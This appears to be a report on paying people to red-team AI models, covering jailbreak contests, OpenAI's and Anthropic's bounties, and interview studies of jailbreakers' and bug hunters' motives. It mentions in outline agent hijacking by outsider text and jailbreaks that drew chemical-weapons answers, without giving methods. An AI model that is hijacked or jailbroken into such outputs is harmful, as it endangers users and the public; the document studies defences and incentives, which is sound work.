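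A $30,000 bounty didn't persuade Pliny the Liberator, one of the best-known jailbreakers, to take part. He works under a pseudonym and favours openness about how models fail. According to the summary of his interview with Latent Space, a podcast about AI, he gave his side of the dispute, covering faults in the demonstration's interface, failures of judging, shifting goals, a demand for open data and his reasons for sitting out the bounty. Anthropic acknowledged problems with grading. Its automatic grader had refused to assess about 1 per cent of submissions, and about 10 per cent on one question, but the company calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26 per cent of outcomes. Anthropic didn't mention the demand for data in that account, and there is no good public record of a reply elsewhere.

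Releasing all the chats would have been risky because they included at least four sets of detailed answers about chemical weapons. Anthropic could have published a filtered selection, but it would have had to check it first, and even failed attempts might have given someone ideas. For a person who wants to add to public knowledge, a larger cash prize is a poor substitute for public data. Tensor Trust's organisers paid players nothing, but they could release their data because the game involved only made-up secrets.

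### What OpenAI's public safety bounty leaves out

OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March 2026. It pays for three main kinds of fault:

- An outsider's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information, or an OpenAI agent does other serious damage.
- A model reveals OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its reasoning.
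- Someone gets round the controls on accounts, such as a ban or a check against automated use.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, though the company occasionally runs private campaigns for the most dangerous ones. It may reward other faults case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can take specific steps to fix them. Following the reasoning in the 2024 rules, the company pays the public for faults that an engineer can fix, but it reserves faults that need research for a small vetted group or pays nothing for them.

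These restrictions affect what people look for. A hobbyist who gets a chatbot to be rude has no reason to report it, so the company has far fewer reports to read. But someone with a serious jailbreak and no track record has no reliable way to be paid for it through these bounties, and might post it online for recognition instead. Anthropic partly addresses this by accepting reports of dangerous universal jailbreaks that people have found on social media and other public sites.

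OpenAI's bounty for hijacked agents requires the fault to occur at least half the time. This rule makes participants repeat their tests, as DEF CON's organisers did in 2024, and screens out flukes. It also gives participants no reason to report rare failures, which can matter in a popular product. A fault that occurs once in a thousand attempts would occur about 1,000 times in a million.

The rewards are modest, with a maximum of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, for a severe and consistently reproducible fault reported with clear recommendations for fixing it. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that the programme had rewarded two vulnerabilities in its first few days, at an average of $500 each. That is too few to judge the programme by, and OpenAI hasn't published fuller results. Anyone good at hijacking agents could also enter Gray Swan's October contest, but it may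 pay nothing for a single good report that would earn a bounty.

### Bonuses for finding software flaws

OpenAI's separate Security Bug Bounty covers conventional flaws in its software, so its large reward increase in November 2026 offers little direct evidence about jailbreaks. The design is still interesting because it pays for particular habits. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The base reward for a critical flaw in a main product can now reach $30,000. An exceptional one can still earn $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses.

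The highest figure, OpenAI's example of $171,925, comes from multiplying the bonuses together. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The top level of the loyalty scheme must add another 15 per cent, because 100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 171,925. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the figure is an illustration and that no one has received it. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. That matches a $30,000 base with the same three bonuses, so someone who qualified for none of them would still earn more than four times the old amount.

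The quality bonus should encourage people to supply a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which helps engineers fix it. Because the bonus is a percentage of the reward, it is a stronger incentive for serious flaws. For someone who values an hour at $50, the $4,500 it adds to a $30,000 reward justifies 90 hours of extra work, while the $75 it adds to a $500 reward justifies an hour and a half. The bonus does nothing to deter bad reports, since a person who sends in a hundred careless ones loses only the time spent on them. The curl project ended its rewards because of bad reports, but Clubic points out that OpenAI didn't present the bonus as a response to that problem.

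The bonus for recent features steers people toward code that few outsiders have examined. Pogorelec adds that short campaigns will have their own bonus funds for newly launched features. The loyalty scheme has five levels and is meant to keep experienced hunters from working on other companies' products. Its top level is called "31337", an old hacker spelling of "elite", so the scheme offers a little status as well as cash. Newcomers gain least from it, and if it draws skilled people away from other companies, software overall may be no safer.

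OpenAI is also applying the new ranges to reports it hasn't yet paid for, and paying the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. This can't affect work already done, but it shows hunters that they won't lose money by reporting promptly. If a company never backdated increases, hunters would have a reason to hold reports back whenever they expected an increase.

Nobody has published results from the November changes, but Quinn's figures provide a rough baseline. Quinn counted 417 rewarded flaws by the spring of 2026, about three years after the programme began, or about 12 a month. The average payment over the latest three months was $591, a tiny fraction of the advertised maximum. If OpenAI reports a higher average next year, much of the rise will reflect the new price list, so the number of serious flaws would be a better measure. That number could also mislead, because OpenAI's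 engineers are using its own models to search for flaws, and the company has brought in researchers from a startup, Cathedral Systems, to do the same. If they find the easier flaws first, outside hunters could work longer for the higher rewards and still report fewer flaws.

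## What participants say about their motives

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people about why they were trying to break ChatGPT. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, starting a few weeks after ChatGPT became public. They approached the people who posted most about jailbreaks on Twitter, Slack and Discord, then asked each one to suggest others. The group included academics, Microsoft and Google employees, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

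The interviews lasted almost an hour on average. The researchers and one of the interviewees marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 different tags, such as fun, challenge and popularity, and sorted the tags into broader categories. The researchers wanted to find out which motives exist, not how common each one is, so they chose not to count them. They still indicate rough numbers by using "most" for more than 14 people, "many" for 7 to 13 and "some" for 4 to 6.

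Most of the 28 people said they attacked models simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Another man described trying something out of curiosity and getting stuck on it for an hour or two. He also admitted to a motive he called banal: "I want somebody to hire me to do this." A survey that allowed only one answer would have missed one of his motives.

Recognition was also hard to separate from fun. When the researchers asked directly about outside rewards, many participants mentioned attention on social media or credit for adding something useful to the discussion. One had reached about 100,000 people with a tweet in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of Chaucer. A former improvisational comedian said publishing his results and replying to people's reactions was part of the play.

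Many participants also worried about harm, but they disagreed about which harms mattered. One wanted the public to understand that AI companies didn't have their models under control. "When faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately," he said. He didn't care whether a model said racist things, but others worried about bias. A contest to find offensive outputs would probably appeal to only some of the people who say they worry about harm.

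### What the early interviews leave out

Participants had little reason to mention prize money, because HackAPrompt, Gray Swan's Arena and the companies' jailbreak bounties all came after the interviews. Some participants did red-teaming or related research for a living, and they did mention pay. The interviews, like Gandalf's million players, therefore show that people will attack models without a prize, but not how the same people would respond if offered one.

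Inie and colleagues looked for people who already shared jailbreaks openly, so they were bound to find some who enjoyed an audience. People who broke models quietly or for criminal purposes were much less likely to be in the sample. The researchers concede that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also define red-teaming as non-malicious, so their finding that participants meant well comes partly from the definition. Of the 12 people they approached who weren't men, only four agreed to an interview.

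Apart from the professionals, most participants estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. Fun may be enough to motivate that much work, but it might not be enough for the month that one potential entrant to the AI Alignment Prize thought a winning essay would take.

### What bug hunters rank highest

People who look for flaws in ordinary software put much more weight on money. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters in 2019 to list the benefits of bug bounties in their own words. They later asked 159 hunters, including a few from the first group, to rate the importance of each benefit on a seven-point scale. They also interviewed 24 hunters, all men.

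The researchers didn't average the ratings, because the step from "moderately" to "very" important may not be the same size as the step from "very" to "extremely". They looked only at which of two benefits each person rated higher, and used these comparisons to give every benefit a score called its worth. In their model, the chance that a hunter prefers benefit A to benefit B is

worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

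Money has a worth of 0.191 and learning 0.170, so the chance that a hunter puts money above learning is 0.191/(0.191 + 0.170), or about 53 per cent. The last column of the table shows the result of the same formula for the other benefits.

| Benefit | Listed it unprompted, out of 56 | Worth | Chance that money ranks above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 42 | 0.191 | n/a |
| Learning | 32 | 0.170 | 53 per cent |
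| Enjoyment or challenge | 20 | 0.140 | 58 per cent |
| Protection from legal action | 4 | 0.118 | 62 per cent |
| Flexible hours and location | 16 | 0.095 | 67 per cent |
| Career | 11 | 0.091 | 68 per cent |
| Community | 3 | 0.071 | 73 per cent |
| Making others more secure | 5 | 0.062 | 75 per cent |
| Reputation | 14 | 0.048 | 80 per cent |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 4 | 0.013 | 94 per cent |

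Money ranks first among participants' motives, only just ahead of learning, and enjoyment isn't far behind. Eight of the 24 interviewees said something else mattered more to them than money, but this isn't a reliable proportion because each interview covered only some of the benefits. One of them sometimes looked for programmes that didn't pay because flaws were easier to find there.

Learning is hard to classify as a motive because a hunter may study a new technology out of interest or to earn more bounties next year. Twelve interviewees described learning as an integral part of the work, either because it happens along the way or because hunters need it to stay relevant. For some of them, then, learning is partly a way to earn more later, and the ranking may understate how much money matters.

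The low score for reputation surprised the researchers, since earlier work had suggested that it might matter as much as money. Hunters may still care about recognition, because the survey described reputation as earning platform points and building a following, which is narrower than public credit or the respect of other experts. Some interviewees wanted a good reputation because it brought invitations to private programmes, and hunters rated those invitations among the more useful things a platform offers. They may see a leaderboard place mainly as a way to get better-paid work.

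Of the 24 hunters interviewed, 18 said they learned by reading other people's published reports. Yet hunters gave little weight to whether a company allowed publication when choosing where to work. A company therefore loses few participants by banning publication, but if every company does so, newcomers will have no reports to learn from. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the findings of their jailbreak bounties secret, so they may depend on public contests and published research to train the people they later invite.

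HackerOne and Bugcrowd survey their own hunters, and their reports also list money and education among the motives. Akgul and colleagues regard these reports as marketing and note that nobody has independently verified them. Both companies sell access to hackers, so they have an obvious interest in describing the hackers as keen and well-meaning.

### Why jailbreakers and bug hunters answer differently

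The two groups lived in different circumstances. Many of the jailbreakers had jobs in technology companies or universities. Among the 159 hunters who rated the benefits, 124 were under 30 and 64 lived in South Asia, where a $500 bounty probably buys much more than it does in San Francisco. The researchers had also found most of the hunters through published reports on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, both of which handle payments. People who care about money are more likely to be on such a platform.

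The wording of the questions must also have affected the answers. Inie and colleagues asked people about an activity that had no agreed name yet. Akgul and colleagues asked about the benefits of bug bounties, and a bounty is by definition a payment. Still, 42 of the 56 hunters in the first survey mentioned money without being prompted by a list, so the later rating scale didn't create the result.

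People answering open questions can leave out things they take for granted. Only four of the 56 hunters named protection from legal action, but it ranked fourth when the researchers included it in a list, and six interviewees said they wouldn't consider a programme without it. The jailbreakers may have similarly overlooked easy access to models such as ChatGPT. None of their attacks would have been possible without it, but people rarely mention access as a motive when they already have it.

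The simplest explanation is that people were describing their motives for the particular activity they were asked about. In late 2022, jailbreaking was a new and mostly unpaid hobby, while bug hunting was already established and paid. A contest like Gray Swan's has elements of both. Its operator could give all participants the list that Akgul and colleagues used, then compare the answers of people who earn nothing with those of regular winners.

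### Researchers who came in through red-teaming data

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for testing language models as part of their research. Fifteen were PhD students, and all 22 had a background in computer science.

Some participants became interested after seeing ordinary users get around a model's safeguards. One saw people on Reddit sharing conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another found an online forum where users discussed how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and collected their posts as data. The users in both cases presumably posted for amusement or attention.

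Other participants wanted to improve technical methods, check whether models met the requirements of the EU's AI Act, or fix the weaknesses they found. The study does not list prize money or career prospects among the main reasons. This is not very surprising, since a PhD student working on red-teaming data is already building a career and may see no need to mention it.

One participant, a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore, got into the field by entering a 2024 red-teaming competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He then expanded the work into larger research projects. He said he didn't much like rewriting prompts, because he thought it contributed little technically. The contest seems to have interested him in the problem even though he wasn't fond of the task it set.

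His case shows that a contest can start a line of research, as the AI Alignment Prize apparently did for Scott Garrabrant, but one case can't show how often this happens. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for people with published datasets or papers and first invited those with the most downloads, citations and other signs of success. Someone who entered the same competition and then returned to other work had almost no chance of being in the study. Tracking all of a contest's entrants for two years, including those who did badly, would give a much better estimate.

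### Valuable work for little pay

Critics of public red-teaming argue that companies get useful labour too cheaply. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They note that volunteers and crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) are cheaper and easier to recruit than experts in AI or in fields such as medicine. They also object that the public can test systems only after companies have built them, and has no part in deciding what to build.

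Earlier contests support this criticism to some extent. Anthropic paid only four of the 339 participants it counted in its 2025 public demonstration. Everyone could have known the terms, and many people presumably enjoyed the challenge. But their enjoyment doesn't settle whether the division of the prize money is fair, because a company can also use failed attempts to learn which defences worked.

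Low pay can also produce poor work. Singh and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found some crowdworkers reusing the same template to complete more tasks, with little thought about whether the results were useful. One interviewee said people wanted to hurry up and get paid. This resembles the machine translations on Taskcn, but crowdworkers earn a fee for each task and contest entrants usually don't. The finding is therefore evidence against low piece rates but not against unpaid contests, whose participants have no reason to rush through work they aren't enjoying.

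Unpaid or uncertain work also favours people with spare time and another income. Four of the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed kept a full-time job for financial stability, and five said uncertainty stopped them from hunting full time. One thought he could earn more than $150,000 a year from bounties but said he would need savings to cover the gaps between payments. An AI safety contest that pays a few winners months after the deadline has the same problem, and the people it excludes may know about harms that a typical entrant has never encountered.

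Supporters of public events reply that participants gain skills and a chance to influence how models behave. An academic who did paid red-teaming for several companies told Singh and colleagues that she learned something from each model that she could use on the next. She thought the arrangement largely benefited both sides, but acknowledged that it was different for people who depended on such temporary work for a living. A human rights specialist used her findings as evidence for her own assessments of technology companies.

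Participants can also bring knowledge that companies lack. At DEF CON in 2023, a community-college student asked a model about the small town in India she came from and got only a vague answer. Few professional testers would have thought of that question or been able to judge the reply. Singh and colleagues add that public events teach people how models fail, which is useful even if the developer learns nothing new.

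Whether participants really have a voice depends on what happens to their findings, and the critics are more persuasive on this point. Companies rarely told the consultants in the study what they had done about the problems reported to them. Volunteers who spend an afternoon at a convention are unlikely to learn more than these paid consultants did. In one case at the 2024 DEF CON event, however, the organisers added a warning to the model card after Colin Shea-Blymyer's report. Bug hunters rated slow or missing replies as the biggest challenge of their work, ahead of disappointing rewards. A prompt and specific reply might therefore keep some participants for less money than a larger prize would.

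Non-disclosure agreements can lead red-teamers to withhold findings from the company that hired them. Some contracted red-teamers told Singh and colleagues that they had decided not to raise a safety issue with the company because doing so might have prevented them from discussing it publicly later. People motivated by concern about harm are probably the most likely to do this.

One interviewee suggested that governments and charitable foundations should help pay red-teamers, so that testers wouldn't depend entirely on the companies they were testing. This would reduce the conflict of interest. It could also widen participation if funders paid for people's time and not just successful results, as Schmidt Sciences did with its guaranteed stipends.

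Pay may also fail to reflect how unpleasant the work can be. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red-teamers with content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, but notes little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teamers inside companies, found that most of their employers offered no formal psychological support. Contest participants can quit more easily than employees, but they may have no colleagues to support them. A prize for the largest number of disturbing outputs also gives them a reason to continue when they would rather stop.

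*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment, a routine for leaving the role behind after each session, and presenting red-teaming as part of a larger mission to protect users. A sense of purpose may well make the work easier to bear. But an organiser could also use the mission to justify paying less, and people who care about preventing harm would be the easiest to persuade.

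### How far to trust the answers

People adjust what they say about their motives to suit their audience. One participant in the 2022–23 interviews spoke of wanting to subjugate AI agents, then asked the researchers not to single him out as the person who said it, so they removed even his participant number from the quotation. Someone who entered a contest such as the AI Alignment Prize mainly for the money might be just as careful, particularly when talking to people who work on AI safety.

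Bug hunters may instead feel pressure to overstate the role of money, because high earnings are a sign of skill in their community. Akgul and colleagues warn that some hunters may have exaggerated their success. If jailbreakers play down money and bug hunters play it up, the real difference between the two groups is smaller than the reported one.

Rankings of motives show what people get out of taking part, not what would change their behaviour, so even honest answers can mislead an organiser. Suppose someone values an afternoon at $100 and expects $90 worth of fun and $20 in winnings from spending it on red-teaming. They would truthfully say that they came for fun, but they would have stayed at home without the prize. Someone else who values the afternoon equally might expect $150 in winnings and $20 worth of fun. They would put money first, but a larger prize wouldn't affect their decision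 to enter, because they were coming anyway. That is why bug hunters on HackerOne can name money as a leading motive and still report only slightly more flaws when bounties rise.

Asking about specific past decisions may produce better answers than asking about motives in general. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read their participants' papers before each interview and based their questions on them, partly to avoid idealised accounts. A contest organiser could ask entrants what they would otherwise have done that week, when they decided to enter and which other contests they had ignored. The replies would still depend on memory, but entrants would find it harder to tailor them to what the organiser hoped to hear.

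The most serious gap is the lack of evidence from people who stayed away. Akgul and colleagues messaged 586 bug hunters and got 159 usable responses in all, so the results cover no more than about 27 per cent of those they messaged. They also acknowledge that they probably missed people who had wanted to hunt for bugs but couldn't. Someone who read a safety contest's rules and decided that the odds were too poor, or the sponsor too untrustworthy, is unlikely to appear in any study of entrants. If the odds put off most non-entrants, interviews with winners would make money look much less important than it is.

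At the contest that HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025, 287 people registered but solved no tasks. The organisers could have asked them why they signed up, what stopped them and whether a guaranteed $50 would have made a difference. Offering $50 to a random half of them at the next event would test their answers about the money.
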